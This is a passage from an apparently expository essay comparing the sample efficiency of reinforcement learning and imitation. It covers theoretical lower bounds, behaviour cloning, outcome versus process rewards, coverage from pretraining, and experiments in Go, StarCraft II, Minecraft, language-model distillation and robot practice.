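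The learner still has to find its weights. It learns almost nothing about other positions from visiting an unrewarded one, because their features barely overlap, so the search takes a number of episodes exponential in H or d, whichever gives fewer. Supervised learning avoids this difficulty because someone else chooses the training examples and the test examples come from the same source. A predictor that always outputs 0 would pass such a test because the winning position is so rare, although that position is the only one that matters in RL.

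Features that can represent the best policy exactly don't help either. In a problem where the learner goes left or right at each level and only one full sequence is rewarded, labeling left +1 and right −1, with one weight per level, makes the best policy linear in a single feature. The learner may still have to try exponentially many sequences, because it must find a long one from rewards alone. Du and colleagues point out that polynomially many examples are enough if the problem has only one step, which makes it ordinary classification, or if the learner has an expert's demonstrations.

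The argument about values relied on a small approximation error, which left open whether exactly linear values would be enough. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that they are not, even for a learner with a simulator. Their environments have an enormous number of actions and give random rewards at the end, and the noise hides the right action's exponentially small advantage. The result depends on this noise, because in a fully deterministic environment with exactly linear values, they note, a known method goes wrong at most d times. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that learning through ordinary episodes can remain exponentially slow even when the best action is always better by at least 1/24. Polynomial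 guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions, for example that the features also give a linear description of what each action leads to.

### Imitating an expert

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on an expert's actions, and supervised fine-tuning on human answers is an example of it. Its traditional weakness is the compounding errors mentioned earlier. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps and cannot recover for the rest of the episode. On average it wastes 0.2 steps of a 20-step episode but about 19 steps of a 200-step one, so an episode ten times as long wastes about 90 times as many steps. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the episode length.

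DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, fixes this by letting the learner act and asking the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reaches. The loss then grows with μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In driving, μ is small because a driver can easily correct a car that has drifted a little, but it is large for the lock, where no expert can recover from a wrong choice.

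Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the horizon penalty came from the older analysis. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

```
shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n
```

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of demonstrations. H does not appear. Older proofs bounded the error at a single step and then multiplied it up over the episode. Foster and colleagues treat the whole episode as one example. Minimising the logarithmic loss, the same loss as in next-token prediction, brings the imitator's distribution over entire episodes close to the expert's. It can lose at most R, and only in episodes where it departs from the expert somewhere. In their experiments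 with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. With separate weights for each step, ln |Π| would itself grow with H. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that under these conditions, even a learner that can query the expert cannot improve on this scaling in general.

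Human writers are not consistent experts, because the same person may phrase an answer in many ways. For such experts, the error can fall as slowly as 1/√n with n demonstrations, and with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. With a single reward for the whole answer, longer answers still do not require more demonstrations. Fine-tuning on human answers therefore does not inevitably suffer from compounding error, though the guarantee is weaker if the network cannot represent how the human writes.

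### Rewards at the end or at every step

In RL, outcome supervision gives a single reward for the whole attempt, while process supervision scores each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs only polynomially more samples than process supervision. Developers have spent heavily on collecting step-by-step scores, partly because learning from outcomes seemed fundamentally harder.

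Another version of the lock shows why. Let the reward be the number of right choices, and let the learner see only the total. Each episode then gives one equation in 20 unknowns, and about 20 sufficiently varied episodes determine every choice. This is linear regression again. Jia and colleagues do much the same with a fixed set of recorded episodes. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals, then pass the fitted rewards to any method that expects step-by-step scores. To judge a policy to within ε, when totals lie between 0 and 1, they need on the order of

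```
H³ × C × log M / ε²   episodes
```

where M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. For each state and action, compare how often the policy being judged gets there with how often the recorded episodes do; C is the largest such ratio.

If random play produced the recorded episodes, C is 2 in the lock that counts right choices, because the best policy always makes the right choice and random play makes it half the time. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a noisy version of this lock to prove a lower bound for learning from totals. In the original lock, the last choice earns the reward only if all 19 earlier choices were right. Random play makes all 20 choices correctly in about one in a million episodes, so C is about a million and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

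The theorem compares a total with the parts that add up to it, so its relevance to training on mathematics is limited, because a check on the final answer is not the sum of marks for correct steps. A teacher who marks each line of a solution provides information that the final check does not contain, and the theorem does not make that information redundant. Jia and colleagues offer a partial substitute when the learner can make further attempts from any point in a solution. They prove that a step's advantage, which is how much it raises or lowers the average final reward, is a valid score for that step.

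When the learner must also collect its own data, learning from total rewards alone takes polynomially many samples in some problems and exponentially many in others. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs polynomially many when some fixed distribution of data would cover every policy under consideration. The paper also constructs a problem with only two steps and a reward function described by d numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough to solve it with step-by-step rewards, but a learner that sees only totals needs exponentially many in d.

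### Coverage from human data

The learners considered so far start out knowing nothing about the lock. A learner that already leans towards the right choices needs far fewer samples, as this table for the original lock shows.

| Chance of making each choice correctly | Chance of the whole sequence | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 1,048,576 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 |
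| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |

A learner at 90% covers the right sequence well enough for RL to start at once. Pretraining on human text can give a model this kind of coverage, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine how in *The Coverage Principle*. They draw answers from the distribution that produced the training data and measure the share to which the model assigns at most 1/N of their probability in that distribution. A smaller share means better coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of N attempts, to succeed.

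Next-token prediction produces coverage because its loss is logarithmic. Giving a human answer 1/N of its proper probability adds log N to the loss on that answer, so a model cannot do this often without a high loss. On its own, this argument is too weak for long answers, because the loss adds up over tokens and the implied number of attempts would grow exponentially with length. The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* is that coverage can improve with more data much faster than the loss does, without the same dependence on length.

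Suppose one human answer in 10,000 uses an unusual method, and a training set of 1,000 answers contains none of them. The model may give the method zero probability, which makes its expected loss infinite even though it covers all but one answer in 10,000. In the paper's experiments on finding paths through graphs, the loss measured against the true distribution kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage better predicted whether one of N attempts would succeed.

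All this assumes that people's answers include successful ones. If humans almost never solve a kind of problem, even perfect imitation of them gives no coverage of its solutions. The proof also concerns best-of-N sampling. For policy-gradient RL, Chen, Huang and colleagues say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. RL can also build coverage during training, if success on easier problems makes success on harder ones more likely.

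### Worst cases and real networks

These bounds give absurdly large numbers for real networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a separate policy, the imitation bound of Foster and colleagues guarantees a shortfall below 0.1, on a task with a maximum reward of 1, only with nearly 900 billion demonstrations. In the fault-diagnosis experiment described earlier, 1,200 correct answers were enough for a large gain. Training from a pretrained starting point evidently explores very few of the possible settings, but the bound is calculated from all of them.

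The exponential lower bounds are too pessimistic when read as forecasts. Du and colleagues argue that almost any choice of features for their tree produces a hard case, but the tree gives the learner no hint of where the reward is along the way. Many real tasks reward partial progress or resemble tasks the learner has met before. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of environments under which plain random exploration needs few samples, and links them to benchmarks on which RL had succeeded. The upper bounds can also be hard to apply in practice. The general method of Chen, Jia and colleagues requires solving an optimisation problem for which they offer no efficient procedure.

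Coverage is the theoretical quantity most useful in practice, but it is hardest to measure where it is poor. The earlier test of prompt difficulty used only 50 attempts per problem. A model would fail all 50 about 60% of the time on a problem with a 1% pass rate, and almost always on one with a pass rate of one in a million. RL could probably make progress on the first problem within a few thousand attempts, but the second is as hard as the lock.

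## Experiments in games learned from human play and from reward

If human data supplies coverage, a program trained on human games should become competent from relatively few examples, and training on reward should then make it better than the people it copied. Games are a good test of this because large records of human play exist, and a computer can play millions more games and score each one without error. Several teams have trained programs for the same game both from human play and from reward, sometimes with the same network.

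### Go from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, with about 250 legal moves in each position and about 150 moves in a game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. They first trained a network to predict the next move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. The network picked the human's move in 57% of the positions kept out of training.

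A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and policy-gradient RL made the winning side's moves more likely. After 1.28 million games, it beat the original network in more than 80% of their games. The RL stage used eight times as many games as the human collection, but it took one day on 50 GPUs, while the imitation stage had taken about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

The human games were too few to train AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The 29.4 million positions contain 29.4 million moves to predict but only 160,000 results. A value network trained on them memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the error on new games fell to 0.234.

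RL did not improve every part of AlphaGo. When the program searched ahead, it played better with the imitation network suggesting moves than with the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games from the KGS server. This is the cleanest comparison in Go between learning from reward and learning from human play.

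| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | KGS collection | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Squared error on results of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained player was better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. At a steady rate, AlphaGo Zero would have played about 1.6 million games by then, ten times the number in the 2016 KGS collection. The network that was better at predicting human moves was therefore the weaker player. Move prediction rewards agreement with people, including agreement with their mistakes, and the KGS players were amateurs. (The paper's text states that the human-trained network also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the errors in its results table point the other way.)

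In self-play, AlphaGo Zero was late to learn some things that people learn early, such as ladders. These are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn them in their first lessons. AlphaGo Zero would presumably have learned them sooner from a few human games.

The best-known result is AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The score is a poor measure of what human data contributed, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same self-play games, the new design was about 1,200 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

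The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also had handcrafted inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match does not show that starting from human games is harmful.

### Learning from search

AlphaGo Zero learned far more from each game than the result. Before every move, it ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and ends with the network's estimate of who is winning. The share of simulations that pass through each move, written π, usually gives a better choice than the network's own move probabilities, p. Training then moves p towards π, and moves the network's predicted result, v, towards the actual result, z:

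```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(move) × log p(move)
```

This leaves out a small term that discourages large weights. The second part is the same supervised loss as in the 17 + 25 example, except that the search supplies the answer instead of a person. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, and half of the search's simulations pass through it. Training pushes up the move's score by 0.45 regardless of who wins, and every position in the game gets this kind of correction. Policy-gradient RL on the result alone would push down the good moves in a lost game along with the bad ones.

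Each move is one of 362 options (361 points and a pass), so it carries at most 8.5 bits of information. The moves chosen over a 150-move game could therefore carry up to about 1,300 bits, while the result carries at most one. The extra information comes from computation on the rules of Go, which determine exactly what position follows each move. At 150 moves per game, the three-day run needed more than a trillion simulations.

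AlphaGo Zero did not learn its moves through policy-gradient updates, so it is not a counterexample to the one-bit limit on those updates. It is also weak evidence about RL in settings where a program cannot search ahead.

### Making self-play cheaper

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi without adding knowledge of either game. AlphaZero's main Go run took the equivalent of about 41 years on a single TPU, Google's training chip. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which also used no human games and surpassed ELF after 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's computation.

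KataGo's main run still took 4.2 million games, almost as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Most of the saving came from using less computation per game, although the network also learned more from each game. One change was to search thoroughly on only a quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest. The network learned moves from the thorough searches, while the quick ones let games finish sooner, which produced more results. Wu notes that data for predicting the winner is scarce, with "only one noisy binary result per entire game".

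KataGo also learned more from each game by predicting the final score and the owner of each point on the board. At the end of a Go game, every point belongs to one side, the other, or both, and the totals decide the winner. If KataGo lost because it misjudged one corner, the errors in its ownership predictions showed where the mistake was. Without these predictions, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest effect of any single change that Wu tested. Multiplying the effects of the tested changes gives about a ninefold saving, and Wu attributes the rest of the fiftyfold gap partly to shorter test runs and partly to differences in engineering.

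*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a later, stronger KataGo network took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as much as the 2019 run. Work on efficiency has continued in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is modelled most closely on KataGo but cautions that a way of dividing computing that suits long games of Go may not suit chess.

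### StarCraft II with and without human data

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. In a game of about ten minutes, a player takes thousands of actions, each chosen from around 10²⁶ possibilities. DeepMind (2019) trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, first by supervised learning and then by RL. AlphaStar's RL used a policy-gradient method and did not search ahead, so it is more like the RL used on language models than AlphaGo Zero's was.

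In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human players, using 971,000 games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. The games came from the top 22% of players, those rated above 3,500. The team then fine-tuned the network on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting network had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players but far below the experts it had learned from in fine-tuning.

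RL raised AlphaStar's rating to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Each of twelve agents learned from about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, using each step twice. A step lasted 0.37 seconds of game time on average, so each agent learned from about 1,100 years of play. Together they used about 13,000 years, roughly 700 times the length of the human games.

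The same paper includes an experiment without the human data. It used one map and one race, and RL ran for 10 billion steps, about a tenth of each agent's training in the full run.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

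On this scale, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418, so RL without human data did not learn to play at all well. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. An agent that can fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to happen to build them and fly them well over thousands of steps. The problem is like the lock, except that here the first correct choices also lower the reward.

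The table also suggests that human data can do more than give RL a quick start. RL from the imitator gained just 84 points, enough to beat it about 62% of the time. Most of the improvement appeared only when training kept using human play, through the penalty and the build orders. Without them, RL probably drifted away from useful human strategies before it had learned to win with those strategies. The experiment does not show whether RL without human data would have caught up given the full 13,000 years.

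A later agent, StarCraft Commander, beat top professional players with about a tenth of the computation AlphaStar used, according to *SCC*. Its developers also combined imitation with RL, so the result doesn't show that an agent can reach this level without human games.

### Evenly matched opponents

Unlike most RL tasks, self-play keeps the pass rate near one half, where a win-or-loss reward is most informative. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time at every level of skill. Even two players who move at random produce a winner, so the learner receives reward from the first game.

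AlphaStar's training used this deliberately for some of its agents. When one of these agents was struggling, the training process chose each opponent with probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. The same quantity determined how useful a prompt was for training a language model. An opponent the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 2% of the time gets about 0.02, so the agent meets the first about 13 times as often.

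Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents. Agents that always played the latest version reached an Elo rating of 1,519, while agents that played all past versions equally often reached 1,143, because they wasted many games on opponents they almost always beat. This result is consistent with agents learning most from even matches, although the choice of opponents affected more than the pass rate.

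A win rate of one half does not guarantee progress, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, and a player can cycle through them indefinitely. Agents that trained only against the latest version were more likely to lose the ability to beat older ones. Their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Agents that trained against an equal mix of current and past opponents did well on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a lowest win rate of 71%.

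### Dota 2 and Minecraft

RL without human games has succeeded in Dota 2, a video game of similar difficulty played between two teams of five. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five entirely through self-play, and reported that it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months. In 2019, OpenAI Five defeated a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents.

That is almost 400 times as much play as RL received in the AlphaStar experiment without human data, which may explain much of the difference. OpenAI Five also had help from handcrafted rewards, simplified rules, a limited choice of characters, and hard-coded programs that made some decisions, as Vinyals and colleagues point out. Rewards for intermediate progress supply human knowledge without human games, and they shorten the search for a first success. OpenAI Five reached a professional level by learning from reward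 alone, but OpenAI did not train a comparable player by imitation, so we don't know how many samples human games would have saved.

OpenAI ran a more direct comparison in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools, in its 2022 project Video PreTraining (VPT). Online videos of Minecraft show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keys and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a network that infers the actions from the video. This network labelled about 70,000 hours (eight years) of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled actions.

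OpenAI then used RL to teach the imitator to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes, and rewarded it for each item needed along the way. The RL-trained imitator made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, while RL from random weights earned almost no reward. As in StarCraft II, RL also needed a penalty for departing from the original imitator's behavior, and stalled at the early items without it.

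The failure to learn from random weights was shown only for this RL method at this budget. Dreamer, which trains inside a learned world model, has since found diamonds without any human data.

### Simulators and unequal budgets

All of these programs practised in the game itself, so their simulator was perfect. At an hour per game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would have taken one pair of human players about 560 years without a break. The AlphaStar team ran 16,000 matches at once for each of its twelve agents. Collecting as many samples would be impractical for a task that has to be practised in the real world, one attempt at a time.

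The two kinds of training also used very different amounts of computation. Silver and colleagues conclude that RL needed "just a few more hours" than training on human games. Those hours measure elapsed time, and self-play had to run 1,600 simulations to produce each position, whereas the human positions already existed. The human-trained network did not receive comparable computation or 4.9 million expert games. More human games would probably have made it stronger, but it would still have been trained to predict human moves rather than to win.

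Large training runs are also too expensive to repeat often. The AlphaGo Zero results come from one run for each of two network sizes, and KataGo's fiftyfold saving comes from one main run. The large differences between AlphaStar with and without human data are unlikely to be due to chance, but KataGo's smaller gains from individual techniques could easily change in another run.

Self-play also has a coverage problem, because a program sees only the positions that it and its opponents reach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents that were trained specifically to defeat KataGo and succeeded, even though KataGo plays better than any human. After millions of games, KataGo still had weaknesses that its usual opponents had never exposed.

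## Experiments on pretrained language models and robots

When RL and supervised training start from the same pretrained language model, the comparison doesn't depend on how one counts the pretraining. But in most recent comparisons of this kind, the supervised examples come from another model rather than people, and that model had often been trained with RL.

### RL against copying a reasoning model

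In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an open pretrained model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. It trained one copy with RL on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 updates. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of more than 5.1 million episodes. It trained the other copy with SFT on about 800,000 examples. Most were solutions that DeepSeek sampled from a partly trained version of R1, its much larger reasoning model, and kept only if they were correct.

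| Test | RL | SFT on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

SFT did better than RL on every test with about a sixth as many samples, counting each SFT example or RL episode as one sample. The SFT examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, and training made two or three passes through them.

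This is a poor test of RL against human data, because neither copy learned mainly from human solutions. The examples existed only because RL had already trained a model with 671 billion weights. According to DeepSeek, training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, including 101,000 for its predecessor R1-Zero. The 32-billion-weight copy benefited from that computation without having to repeat it. The test does show that a small model learns much faster from a good reasoning model's solutions than from its own attempts.

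The results of RL also depended heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with nearly the same recipe and about the same number of episodes, but started from the 671-billion-weight model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the smaller model reached 47.0%. In earlier trials with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models' answers grew longer, but with repetition rather than reasoning.

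### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines RL's practice on the student's own mistakes with feedback on every token, as in SFT. The student writes the answers, and a stronger model, the teacher, marks each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article of October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each token that the student wrote.
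3. Each token earns a reward equal to the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

```
reward for a token = ln P_teacher(token | prompt, earlier tokens)
                   − ln P_student(token | prompt, earlier tokens)
```

The negative of this reward, averaged over the student's own answers, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

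Suppose a student answers 17 + 25 with "7 + 5 = 12. 1 + 2 = 3. Answer: 32". After "12.", the student gives "1" a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives it 1% and would nearly always write "Carry" instead. The reward for that token is ln(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. The correct opening earns a reward near zero, because both models give it a high probability. The wrong answer, 32, also earns a reward near zero, because it follows from "1 + 2 = 3".

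Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real answer from a small model, which treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

The procedure resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. It needs no answer key, and the teacher can mark an answer before the student has finished it. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) therefore trains on only the opening part of each answer. Training on full answers can still take a lot of compute. The budget for 60 updates of a student with 8 billion weights was seven days on eight GPUs (1,344 GPU-hours).

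The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy distillation with RL. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-weight model, which had already gone through SFT on larger models' outputs, and used only mathematics and coding questions.

| | Starting model | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
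| LiveCodeBench | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. That figure excludes the training of the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model that had gone through two stages of RL. Alibaba still saved compute, because it had built the larger models anyway. A developer training the world's strongest model would have no stronger model to distill from.

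Thinking Machines roughly repeated the experiment. SFT on 400,000 examples brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Those updates used about 77,000 prompts with four answers to each, or roughly 300,000 episodes. Extrapolating from the SFT results suggests that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth as much computation as SFT would have, or a thirtieth if the computation used to generate the SFT examples is included. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the student's base model.

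### Checking the 50- to 100-fold saving

Thinking Machines also reports, from a separate experiment, that on-policy distillation can use 50 to 100 times less computation than RL. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70, a reduction of 7 to 10 times. The rest of the saving came from using less computation per update, since distillation worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

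The experiment compares the training needed to find a policy with the training needed to copy it. If RL takes 100 units of training, copying the result takes one or two more, so a developer who wants a single trained model saves nothing. Copying saves training when many models copy the same RL run. Training ten models separately with RL would take 1,000 units, while one RL run and ten copies would take 110 to 120, about eight or nine times less, provided that every copy is as easy to teach as the one in this experiment.

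Thinking Machines' explanation is that RL spends most of its computation on search, trying small variations of a strategy until one works better. A model that copies the final strategy can skip the intermediate ones. Human demonstrations are informative for the same reason, because a person has already done the search.

### Learning from a record of past attempts

A model can also act as its own teacher if the teaching copy sees information that the learning copy does not, which is called self-distillation. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation to train agents, which are language models that act over many turns, for example by editing files and running tests. They call their method Experience Distillation.

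The agent first attempts a task several times with the record of its earlier attempts in the prompt (in-context learning). The model then revisits each turn in the record. Given the situation at that turn and a digest of what happened in all the attempts, it writes what it would do now. Finally, SFT trains a copy of the model to make these better decisions without the digest. The last two stages need no further episodes because the new decisions are not carried out.

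In one test task, a text game about a murder, the agent had repeatedly died by entering a restaurant. After training, it avoided the restaurant even though its prompt contained no record of those deaths.

| | 749 software tasks (success rate) | Six text games (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Original model with the record in its prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| SFT directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
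| RL | 17.7% | 29.9 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Episodes per task: RL | 505 | 448 |
| Episodes per task: Experience Distillation | about 53 | about 8 |

The RL method was PPO on the software tasks and GRPO on the games, both of which are policy-gradient methods. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO compares each attempt with others in the same group. Experience Distillation beat PPO with 9.6 times fewer episodes and GRPO with 57.2 times fewer.

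Putting the record in the prompt improved performance on the software tasks. Experience Distillation kept 64.8% of that improvement, while direct SFT on the record kept only 3.8%, even though both methods used the same episodes. This is probably because the record consists largely of failed attempts, which SFT trains the model to imitate along with the eventual success.

The ratios depend on how samples are counted. GRPO ran for 448 episodes but reached its best score after 240, and counting only those would reduce the ratio from 57 to about 31. On the software tasks, each attempt continued from the files the previous one had left, so a series of attempts resembles one long episode more than several fresh ones. It is therefore debatable whether the attempts should count as separate samples.

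The tests also used the tasks the agent had practised on. Gou and colleagues kept only records that ended in success after at least one failure, so the teaching copy had information about a working repair for each bug. The success rate rose by 46 percentage points on the practised tasks, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 software tasks outside the training set. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the practised tasks, which is useful for an agent that repeats the same job every day but much less useful for building general skill.

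Experience Distillation needs fewer episodes partly because it uses more computation, much as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. The record for the software tasks held 61.7 million tokens, and the teaching copy generated up to 2.8 times as many. When it generated only 0.17 times as many, the student kept 31.8% of the improvement instead of 64.8%.

On-policy distillation failed in this setting. In two of the games, it kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement, while the standard method kept 96.7% and 98.4%. Gou and colleagues hypothesize that a student without the record hardly ever makes the decisions that matter, so the teacher can't reward them. In Thinking Machines' experiments, either earlier training had brought the student closer to the teacher, or the teacher was an RL-trained version of the student.

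RL can fail for the same reason in a small puzzle. The agent presses three coloured buttons, with 18 possible sequences, and earns a reward only for the right one. Before training, the model nearly always chose one of two sequences. When one of these was correct, the model started with a success rate of 60%, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the correct sequence was red, red, green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the rate was still zero after eight updates. An agent that never repeated a failed sequence would need at most 18 attempts. The puzzle resembles the combination lock, but the model's initial preference for two sequences made it harder than it would have been with random guessing.

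### Few problems, many episodes

RL can work with very few distinct problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that RL on a single problem could improve reasoning as much as RL on thousands. The improvement extended to other subjects and continued after the model had mastered the training problem.

The reasoning RL stage of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model also used only a few problems, 3,995, and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates. R1-Zero used about 208,000 problems, estimated from its 10,400 updates of 32 problems each, which covered the collection 1.6 times. The two runs are not directly comparable, because the Qwen3 model had first been trained with SFT on worked solutions.

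Training on a few problems can still involve many episodes, because a model can attempt the same problem repeatedly and each attempt is different. With 64 attempts per update and 500 updates, a single problem gives 32,000 episodes. Yang and colleagues found that many attempts per problem helped. Thinking Machines ran on-policy distillation with one prompt and approximately matched the teacher, but the student wrote 5,120 answers to that prompt. Reusing a problem saves the work of writing more problems and checking their answers, but every attempt still requires computation.

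The result for one problem is surprising because the run could have received so little information. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, all the right-or-wrong verdicts together can reveal at most 10 bits, too few to contain much mathematics. The many episodes must therefore help in another way, most plausibly by averaging out accidents of wording so that useful habits, such as checking a result, remain. The paper concludes that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model".

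Thinking Machines describes the result of RL on one problem as a success in some settings, but warns that repeated RL on the same prompt often teaches a model, especially a large one, only the final answer.

### Practice on robots

Robot episodes run in real time, and a person must give full attention to each demonstration. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) compared a robot's own practice against additional human demonstrations. They completed the work at Google DeepMind in April 2024, starting from PaLI, a model with 3 billion weights pretrained on images and text. In the main task, a robot arm pushed coloured blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon".

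In the first stage, SFT on human demonstrations taught the model to choose actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. In the second stage, the robot practised, and its reward was the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps. If the prediction drops from 30 steps to 26, the reward is 4. If the arm then knocks the block away and the prediction rises to 40, the reward is −14. The prediction also shows when the task is finished, so no person has to score the attempts. Because the reward comes at every step, this kind of RL gets more information from each episode than it would from a single verdict.

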